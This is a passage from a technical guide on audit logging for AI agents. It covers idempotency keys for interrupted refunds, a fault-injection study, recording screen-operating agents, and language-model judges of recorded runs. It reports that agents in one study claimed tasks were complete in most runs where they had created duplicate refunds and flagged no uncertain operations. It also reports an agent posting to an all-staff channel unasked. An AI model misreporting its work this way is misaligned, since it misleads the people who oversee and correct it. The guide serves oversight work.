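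Models can also choose the wrong key. Liu, Liu and Lu gave three OpenAI models the valid key for an interrupted action and a useless one. When the prompt called the useless key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the useless one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. The other two models always chose correctly, but an operator shouldn't have to depend on the wording of a label.

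The harness should therefore use the action identifier from the intent record as the key, so the model never has to choose one. In Li's tests, agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of those retries produced a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that had sent the original request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

The harness must still decide whether a new request from the model is a repeat. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key as a hash of the agent, the type of action, the contents and a time interval. Within one interval, this key has the same weakness as a hash of the arguments, because refunds for two identical lamps would count as one. It can also fail across intervals. If intervals last ten minutes, and the agent sends a refund at 10:19 and retries at 10:21, the retry gets a new key and may create a duplicate.

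When an agent submits a whole program instead of single calls, the order of the calls can help tell identical ones apart. Liu and colleagues' system replays the results of finished writes when it runs a repaired program. If the program makes two identical refunds, the first gets the first stored result and the second gets the second, so the refunds for both lamps count. If the repair has changed the arguments of a finished write, the system stops replaying. There is no such fixed order when a model chooses each call as it goes.

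The shop would do better to tie the key to what the refund is for, such as "order 4417, lamp 1". A reworded request for lamp 1 then gets the same key, and a request for lamp 2 gets a different one. The harness should also hold back any other refund on the same payment while that payment has an open intent record. To retry a refund that has definitely failed, the shop needs a new key, because the service may return the stored error for the old one.

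### Xu's fault-injection study

In November 2026 Xu published an experiment that deliberately interrupts an agent's actions and compares the results of different safeguards. Two language models wrote 96 responses to 24 constructed cases. Xu reused these saved responses in every trial, so differences between the systems couldn't come from the models. The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case from one state to another.

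The target was a small database with its own record of every operation, separate from the log of the system under test. This independent record let Xu count what had happened even when that log was wrong or incomplete. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. Of each set, 4,000 had no fault, and the rest used these ten types:

1. Invalid or outdated permission
2. A crash after the intent record
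3. A crash after the action started but before it took effect
4. A lost or delayed reply
5. A crash after the effect but before the completion record
6. A failure to save evidence of the action
7. A failure to write the completion record
8. A pause or a forced stop
9. The same request delivered again
10. Tampering with the evidence

Xu compared four systems, and also the full system with one part removed at a time:

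| System | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Fail-open | None that last, and it runs actions even without valid permission |
| Fail-closed | Refuses actions without valid permission |
| Logged | The same, with permissions and an ordinary log saved to disk |
| Full | Also has a ledger of intent and completion records, keys, reconciliation and sealed evidence |
| Full without ledger | Still has keys at the target |
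| Full without reconciliation | Still has the ledger and keys |
| Full without sealing | Can't detect changes to its evidence |

The main counts were the same on both platforms:

| Outcome | Full system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated effects | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each of the three simpler systems |
| Orphaned effects, which have no final entry in the ledger | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
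| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |
| Unclear outcomes after a crash that followed the effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Detected changes to evidence | 89 of 89 | 0 of 89 without sealing |

The system without reconciliation produced no duplicates, but it couldn't determine the outcome of any of the 100 interrupted actions. This is the study's clearest evidence that a system can prevent duplicates without knowing whether an action happened. It doesn't quite show that keys can't reveal an outcome, because Xu's system reports an unfinished action as unclear when someone requests it again. A harness following Jena and Dalal's rules could instead resend the action with its key and receive the original result.

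The 170 orphaned effects are less surprising, because a system without completion records cannot close an action. The fall in recoveries from 300 to 200 is more informative, but Xu removed four features of the ledger together, so it is unclear which ones caused the fall.

Xu couldn't confirm from the original trials whether replies had been lost or delayed, so Xu ran a further experiment on that fault. The full system repeated none of 100 actions, and each simpler system repeated 66. All the repeated actions were alerts and tickets. No case transition happened twice, even without keys, because the target moved a case only if it was still in the expected earlier state.

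These safeguards slowed the system down. Without faults, the full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the fail-open one (3.0 versus 20.6 on Windows, and 41.9 versus 318.8 on Linux). On Windows, where the output went to an external USB drive, the median action took about 91 milliseconds longer. The slowdown would affect a system that processes thousands of actions a minute, but would hardly matter for a support agent that spends seconds waiting for its model.

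The full system also left 75 of 100 trials unresolved when evidence writes failed, because it does not mark an action as complete without saved evidence. An operator who copies this design needs staff who can resolve these cases by hand.

### What one machine and a controlled target can't show

Xu built both the systems and the target, and the target always honoured the keys. A real payment service may delete keys, delay its list of refunds or be unreachable when the harness needs an answer. None of the ten faults was a request that takes effect after the harness has checked, the case in which most retries went wrong in Li's simulation. The perfect scores for reconciliation therefore depend on the harness being able to get a definite answer from the target.

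Each trial ran on a single machine, so the study doesn't cover two agents working on the same order or a network failure between servers. It tested program crashes, which differ from power cuts and broken disks. The 7,513 trials repeat the same 24 cases on both platforms, so the matching results show that one program behaves consistently on two machines, but they don't predict how often duplicates would occur in a shop.

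### Targets with neither keys nor a lookup

Suppose the shop has to pay some refunds through an old banking system that accepts no keys and offers no list of transfers. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* argues that no procedure on the caller's side can then settle the outcome of an interrupted call without risking a wrong guess. Databases can settle an interrupted transaction because all the participants follow a recovery procedure, but an outside tool doesn't have to follow one. MCP doesn't solve this problem, because its idempotent hint supplies no key and its experimental feature for checking the status of a long task depends on a reference that can be lost with the reply.

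The shop still has some options:

- It can look for a conditional form of the action, such as "pay this claim if it is still unpaid", so that a repeat has no effect.
- It can get evidence from elsewhere, such as the bank statement or the customer.
- It can decide in advance which mistake is worse. Two warnings about a gas leak are better than none, so the harness should resend the warning. It shouldn't resend a bank transfer.
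- It can ask a person to settle the matter before anyone acts again.

The shop should also turn off automatic retries in the software that sends the request, since these happen before an error reaches the model or the harness. In Li's tests, such retries cut the share of runs with exactly one effect from 72% to 50%.

Surprisingly, agents in those tests created fewer duplicates when they had no lookup, at a rate of 13% compared with 28 to 31% for writes they could look up. Without a lookup, the strongest models asked the human operator in 87% of runs, but when they had one, they relied on it even when it couldn't yet include the change. The simulated operator always knew whether the change had happened, which a real one often won't, but agents with an unreliable lookup should still ask people.

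### Recording "unknown"

If a log accepts only "success" and "failure", the harness has to guess when a call is interrupted, and later readers will take the guess for a fact. The log has to allow "unknown" as an outcome, and the harness should set it without relying on the model. Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had created a duplicate. In 80% of those runs, they also listed no operation as uncertain, although the report form asked for uncertain operations.

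With invented values, the log of an interrupted refund might look like this:

```
10:14:06   intent       act_901   create_refund   12000   order 4417
10:16:40   check        act_901   no refund listed, may still arrive
10:16:40   unknown      act_901   next check 11:15, assigned to Supervisor 2
11:15:02   check        act_901   refund re_81, 12000, identifier matches
11:15:02   completion   act_901   succeeded, found by lookup
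```

The harness adds the later entries without deleting the earlier ones. If the customer calls at 10:30, staff can see that they should neither promise the money nor send it again. If the matter is still open the next morning, the log shows who has to deal with it.

The harness should use "unknown" only when neither a retry nor a lookup can settle the outcome. In the 19 decisions that GPT-5.6 Luna left unresolved, it had a valid key and could have completed the action safely. If the key is still valid and the shop still wants the refund, the harness should retry with that key.

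## Recording agents that work through a screen

A call to `create_refund` has a name and arguments that describe the action. Many systems have no such tool, and an agent can reach them only through a website or desktop program made for people. A computer-use agent operates these by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Even a complete and accurate log of its calls can leave a reader with almost no idea what the agent did.

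### Screenshot in, click out

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a set of 17 small tools, such as `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type` and `scroll`. They work in a loop:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model.
2. The model replies with one or more actions, for example a left click at 640, 412, which means 640 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 412 from the top.
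3. The harness carries out the actions in order.
4. It returns a result for each one. For a click, a short text such as "OK" is enough.
5. The model receives a new screenshot and chooses the next actions.

OpenAI's *Computer use* describes much the same loop, with an ordered list of actions followed by one updated screenshot.

The harness can carry out "click at 640, 412" without any other information, but those coordinates alone don't record what was clicked, because that depends on what is at that point when the click lands. The position is like a variable in a delete command, and its resolved value is the button or link underneath. Anthropic's tool also lets the model omit the position and click wherever the cursor is. Text from `type` goes into whichever field has the focus, usually the last one clicked.

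Nobody can classify a click as read-only from its arguments either. The same click might open a help page or pay out 120 euros.

The logged position of a click can also differ from where the click landed. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends shrinking screenshots before sending them. If the screen is 1,920 pixels wide and the screenshot 1,280, the harness has to multiply the model's coordinates by 1.5, so (640, 412) becomes (960, 618). Orgo, a company that rents out computers for agents, warns that if a developer forgets this step, every click lands short of its target and no error appears. The record should therefore contain the position the model chose, the position the harness clicked and the size of the screenshot.

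### What the recorder can store

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Size for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots before and after each step | What was visible at those moments | Anything in between, and parts of the page outside the window | 120 MB |
| Video | The order and timing of everything visible | Which control received a click, and what the browser sent | 22 MB |
| Page structure and its changes | Text, fields and buttons, in searchable form | Drawings, videos and some embedded pages | 2 MB |
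| Label of the element clicked | "Button: Refund" | Unlabelled controls, and which of several identical buttons it was | 0.04 MB |
| Address of the page | Often the order or payment on display | Changes that leave the address the same | 0.02 MB |
| Network requests | What the browser sent to the website and when | What the agent saw, and changes inside the website's own systems | 4 MB, or 24 MB with contents |
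| Downloads | The files that the agent fetched | Whether it read them | 1 MB for two invoices |

The sizes are rough. The screenshot figure is based on two images of 300 kilobytes per step. The video figure is based on *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), which reports 850 screen recordings, 166 hours in all, stored in 11.1 gigabytes. That is about 13 megabytes per recording, and the median task had 121 steps, so 200 steps would take about 22 megabytes. Video is smaller than a set of screenshots because it stores mainly what changes from one frame to the next.

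The table's figure for page structure is based on the vendor's claim in Scrapeless' *Session Replay* that such recordings are 90% smaller than video. A page with live prices or animations would take far more space. The other rows assume 200 bytes per label, 100 bytes per address, and ten network requests per step with 2 kilobytes of headers and timings each, plus 10 kilobytes if the recorder keeps their contents.

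Labels come from the accessibility tree, the description of a screen's controls that programs for blind users read aloud. Keeping the whole tree at every step takes more space than keeping one label. *Tactile* (2026) describes a test in which an agent scheduled a Zoom meeting, and the tree grew from 52 elements to 468 when the date picker opened. At 100 bytes per element, 200 trees of these sizes would take about 1 to 9 megabytes. Tactile's log keeps the elements that were visible to the agent, the one it selected and the action it performed, so a reader can also see what else the agent could have selected.

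### Why one company went back to recording pixels

Replaying the page's structure can give an inaccurate record of a session, although it looks like the best compromise in the table. Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, used this method until January 2026. Its recorder logged changes to the page and later rebuilt the page from them. *This week we fixed the worst part of Browserbase* (Dhami, 2026) explains why the company stopped. Embedded pages, drawings and video players often didn't appear in the replay, and the worst replays looked right at first glance but were wrong. A replay could also load current data, so a developer looking at last week's session saw today's figures.

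Browserbase now captures an image whenever the screen changes and timestamps it to a fraction of a second. Other computers turn the images into video later. Since customers replay only about 8% of sessions, Browserbase can encode the first 30 seconds of a recording and leave the rest until someone watches it.

Cloudflare's *Session recording* describes a product that still uses the older method, with the same open-source recorder, rrweb. The gaps it lists include pages embedded from another site, which the recorder doesn't capture. Shops often embed the card form from their payment company's site, so a recording of a purchase may not include that form.

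A reader can't search a screen video for "order 4417" or tell which of two overlapping buttons received a click. A video and a list of network requests work well together because neither depends on rebuilding the page.

### A refund on a page that moves

Suppose the shop's agent has to refund 120 euros on order 4417 through the payment service's website. The page lists payments in rows 48 pixels high, each with a "Refund" button. In the screenshot, the button for order 4417 is at coordinates (640, 412), and the row above it is for order 4416.

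While the model is choosing its actions, a notice about planned maintenance loads at the top of the page. It is 48 pixels high and pushes every row down by one, so the button at 640, 412 now belongs to order 4416. The model has sent its actions as a batch, and the harness logs them:

```
call_71   left_click   640, 412   OK
call_72   type         120.00     OK
call_73   key          Return     OK
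call_74   screenshot              image returned
```

The last screenshot shows "Refund of 120.00 euros created" but no order number. The agent tells the customer who placed order 4417 that the money is on its way, but the refund goes to another customer.

| Evidence | What it contains | Does it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot that the model received | Order 4417 at 640, 412 | No, it supports the wrong conclusion |
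| Screenshot just before the click | The notice, and order 4416 at 640, 412 | Yes |
| Label alone | "Refund" | No, every row has the same one |
| Label with its row | "Refund", order 4416 | Yes |
| Address after the click | `/payments/pay_4416/refund` | Yes |
| Network request | `pay_4416`, 12000 | Yes |
| Final screenshot | "Refund of 120.00 euros created" | No |

A log that keeps only the images sent to the model would mislead an investigator here. The recorder needs to take its own screenshot at the moment of the click and mark the click's position on it.

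*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes preventing such mistakes with a small program that checks, just before each action, whether elements, text or positions on the page have changed since the model saw it. If the program finds a relevant change, it pauses and notifies the user. Sample code from OpenAI checks only where the intended control is now, and refuses to click if the chosen position is outside it. This works only if the developer knows in advance which control the agent should use. With either method, the page can still move in the instant between the check and the click, so the log needs the screenshot as well as the result of the check.

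### Grouping clicks into one action

The log should group clicks into actions such as "refund 120 euros on order 4417", so a supervisor can see what the agent did today without reading 200 clicks. It should keep the individual clicks under each action.

It makes more sense to group steps by effect than by model reply or by page, so that one action consists of all the steps that lead to one change in the target system. The step that triggers the change is the commit, and steps with no commit after them are a look-up or an abandoned form. Each model reply is a batch of steps, but a refund may take three replies, and one reply may contain two refunds. Grouping by page fails for forms that spread over several pages.

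In the example, the commit is the Return key, not a click on a button. The harness can look for it in two ways:

- Before the step, it can check the label of the control. "Pay", "Send" and "Delete" are likely commits. "Next" usually isn't, but on some websites it places the order.
- After the step, it can check the network requests. Browsers normally use the request type `POST` to submit a form. Some websites use it for searches too, and others save each field as soon as the user leaves it, so one form can have ten commits.

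Only the first method works in time for an intent record or an approval. When a label is unclear, the harness should treat the step as a commit. Anthropic advises developers who use human confirmation to ask for it before each action in a batch, because one batch can complete a whole multistep task. A supervisor who approved the whole batch above at once would have seen only the old screenshot.

With invented values, the grouped record could look like this:

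```
act_915     refund 120.00 euros, order 4417
  call_71   left_click   "Refund", order 4416
  call_72   type         "Amount", 120.00
  call_73   key Return   COMMIT   sent: pay_4416, 12000
  call_74   screenshot
```

The top line comes from the task, and the commit line comes from the browser's request. A program can compare the two order numbers without an image.

Under Anthropic's rules, the harness stops a batch at the first failed action and returns an error for every later action, with the text "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed." A reader shouldn't count these later errors as failed actions.

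OpenAI recommends letting its model GPT-6 Astra write a script that moves the mouse and presses the keys. One call can then click "Refund" in fifty rows. As with other scripts, the harness has to log the steps inside it, which it can do by adding a recorder to the mouse and keyboard functions the script uses.

Finally, the group needs a link to the recording. Steel, another browser provider, tells developers to store their own task number together with the identifiers of the model's reply, the call and the browser session. Without these, the shop may have no way to find the relevant two seconds of video.

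Full screenshots are most useful around the commit. The shop needs less than 5 megabytes of storage if it keeps two screenshots from around that point, plus the labels, addresses and network requests (without their contents) for all 200 steps.

### What products record and for how long

| Product | What it records | On by default | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore Browser | Page changes, clicks and form entries, console messages, network requests | No | As long as the customer keeps it |
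| Browserbase | Video of up to ten tabs, console messages, network requests | Yes | Up to 30 days, or 24 hours for customers with their own storage |
| Cloudflare Browser Run | Page changes, mouse and keyboard events, network requests | No | 30 days |

AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* explains that AgentCore Browser saves recordings in the customer's own storage, so the customer decides when to delete them. Browserbase lets customers download the video before it expires. If an agent opens an eleventh tab while ten are recording, the replay won't include it. Cloudflare's recordings stop after two hours. Browserless, a similar service, keeps replays for 1 to 90 days depending on the plan, according to its *Session Replay*.

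These periods are short for an audit log. If a customer disputed a refund after six weeks, the standard Browserbase and Cloudflare recordings would be gone. The shop should copy at least the commit screenshots and requests into its own log.

With Anthropic's computer use tool and OpenAI's programming interface, the developer runs or rents the browser or desktop, and so is responsible for the recorder. The model company still receives the screenshots. OpenAI notes that setting `store` to false in a request doesn't remove every form of data retention. Anthropic lists its tool as eligible for an arrangement in which the company keeps no data, except with certain models.

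OpenAI also sells finished products to people who don't program. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes one of these products, which the company has since withdrawn. The agent's screenshots stayed in the conversation until the user deleted it, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. Companies could export their employees' conversations through a compliance interface, so an auditor could read what an employee had asked for, but the export didn't include the agent's individual actions, such as clicks.

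### When a person takes over to type a password

Many websites require a password, and the products handle this moment in quite different ways.

The current successor to ChatGPT agent pauses at a supported sign-in page and shows the user a separate form. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the username and password go straight to the remote browser. The model can't see them and ChatGPT doesn't store them. With the older ChatGPT agent, the user took control of the browser, and OpenAI captured no screenshots until the user handed control back.

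Browserbase advises customers to turn off recording and logging for sessions that handle passwords. This choice applies to the whole session, and nobody can turn recording back on after the session starts. If an agent spends ten seconds signing in and then an hour issuing refunds, the shop has no recording of the refunds. Staff can still watch the session live, but Browserbase's support team has no records to consult if something goes wrong. If the shop can carry a saved login from one session to the next, it would do better to sign in during a short unrecorded session and record the next one.

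AgentCore Browser lets a person take over a session from the agent and give it back. AWS's instructions don't mention pausing the recording or masking what the person types, so customers should test with a fake password to see whether it appears in the recording.

Giving the model the password is the least private method. For tasks that need a login, Anthropic suggests putting the username and password in the prompt between special tags, although the same page advises keeping account details away from the model where possible. The password then appears in both the prompt and the arguments of the `type` call, and hiding it in the video doesn't remove it from either.

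A pause in the recording also leaves a gap during which a person can do anything. Suppose a supervisor takes over to sign in and, while there, changes the refund from 120 to 100 euros. If the recording resumes afterwards, the change looks like the agent's work. The log should mark both ends of the gap:

```
10:20:11   takeover begins   Supervisor 2, to sign in, recording paused
10:21:03   takeover ends     signed in as shop-refunds, screenshot taken
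```

The account name matters because the sign-in stays active after the takeover ends. In OpenAI's cloud browser, it carries over to later tasks until it expires. If the agent makes a refund three days later, the payment service may list it under the supervisor's account, even though the supervisor wasn't there.

### Can anyone tell from a recording whether the agent did the task?

Watching hours of recordings is slow, so operators and researchers have language models judge them. Experiments with these judges also show how useful each kind of evidence is. An early benchmark, AgentRewardBench (2025), tested judges on 1,302 runs of web agents. Lù and colleagues reported that, for each judge, more than 30% of the runs it called successful were actually unsuccessful.

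Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs of agents on Android phones and had people label each one a success or a failure. They then varied what the judge received. The figures are the percentage of runs that two of the judge models labelled correctly:

| Evidence | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Final screen and its list of elements | 76.4 | 81.5 |
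| Actions and elements as text, normally without images | 88.2 | 84.6 |
| 3 screenshots, full resolution | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| The same, with lists of elements | 86.7 | 84.1 |
| The same 3, with the agent's reasoning instead | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| 16 screenshots, 1/4 resolution | 91.2 | 86.5 |
| 48 screenshots, 1/16 resolution | 90.6 | 85.6 |
| 192 screenshots, 1/64 resolution | 86.6 | 82.3 |

The first two rows come from judges with different instructions, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little. The last three rows can be compared more fairly, because those sets take about the same amount of processing. Judges did better with 16 readable images than with 192 blurry ones. For the shop, 16 screenshots spread over a session would add about 5 megabytes at full size. The final screen alone was the weakest evidence for GPT-5 mini, which fits the refund example, where the last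 image looked perfect.

The best figures are close to the limit of what the labels can support, because pairs of human annotators agreed in only 88.4% of cases before discussing their differences.

The agent's reasoning helped GPT-5 mini slightly but did not help Qwen. *EVIDENT* (2026) excludes it on principle. Its judge first lists what is visible in the screenshots, then counts a claim from the agent's reasoning only if it also appeared on the screen. This rule is better for an audit, because the reasoning of an agent that clicked the wrong row by mistake would still describe the right one.

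Lù and colleagues made the task harder by having people record pairs of similar tasks on desktop computers and then swapping the instructions, so that competent work didn't match its request. In one case the instruction called for a triangle in a logo, but the 115-step recording contained a pentagon. On the 528 hardest items, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9%, the average of its accuracy on successes (71.8%) and on failures (90.0%). Guessing would give 50%.

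Searching the recording didn't help every judge. GPT-5.5 scored only 68.6% when it received the whole recording at once, but the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B scored higher that way (77.6%) than when it searched (70.4%). Newer models may well score higher than either.

When Lù and colleagues left out the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9% of the recordings successful, including the mismatched ones, so the log has to keep the user's request with the recording. The judges were also worst at identifying unwanted side effects. In one recording, the agent completed the work but sent a status message to an all-staff channel, which the instruction hadn't asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording, but GPT-5.5 did not. The benchmark provides only screenshots and logged actions, not the applications' data, so a better record might have made such cases easier to judge.

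*AJ-Bench* (2026) gives the judge that view by letting it inspect the real environment after the run, just as one would read a refund back from the payment service. The benchmark's instructions state that a long accessibility tree may be cut off and that the judge must not guess what the missing part contains. A recorder that shortens a tree should likewise mark where it stopped.

### Blurring and masking images

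Text filters miss whatever appears in a screenshot, such as other customers' names in the rows above and below.

A recorder that stores page structure can remove a value before any image exists. Cloudflare's recorder masks the content of every input field by default. This hides passwords, but it also hides the 120.00 in the amount field, so the replay wouldn't show if an agent had typed 1200.00 instead. The amount may still be in Cloudflare's separate network recording, which includes request contents where available. A masked password may be there too, so the shop should check.

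Anchor Browser offers finer control over masking. It masks passwords, email addresses, phone numbers, payment fields and API keys, and customers can add rules for particular fields on particular sites. Such a rule can stop working without notice if the website renames the field.

With images and video, the recorder has to find the sensitive area by reading the text in the picture or by asking the browser where the field is. Both can fail:

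- The page moves between the measurement and the screenshot, as it did in the refund example, and the black box covers the wrong row.
- The value also appears outside its field, for instance on a confirmation page, in a list of suggestions or after someone clicks "show password".
- A video repeats the same value in many frames, and one unmasked frame is enough to reveal it. If a detector finds an account number in 99% of frames and its misses are independent, the chance that it hides the number in all 200 frames is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Real misses tend to cluster, so the chance is probably better than that, but a high score on single images promises little for video.

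Blurring doesn't reliably hide text. Someone who knows the font can draw every possible four-digit code, blur each one in the same way and see which matches. An attacker can guess the content of a plain hash in the same way. A solid box prevents this attack if the recorder paints it into the image itself, but anyone can remove a box that is a separate layer.

The recorder should mark each masked area, as it does redacted text, because a reader could otherwise mistake a faulty screenshot for a masked one. An earlier version of OpenAI's cloud browser page warned that a final screenshot could be blank even though the task was complete.

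Keeping secrets off the screen is safer, using a separate sign-in form or a component that fills in the password outside the agent's view. For personal data that has to be visible, the shop can heavily mask the ordinary screenshots and keep unmasked ones from just before and after each commit in sealed storage. If the wrong customer gets 120 euros, two people can then open both images and see which row the agent clicked.
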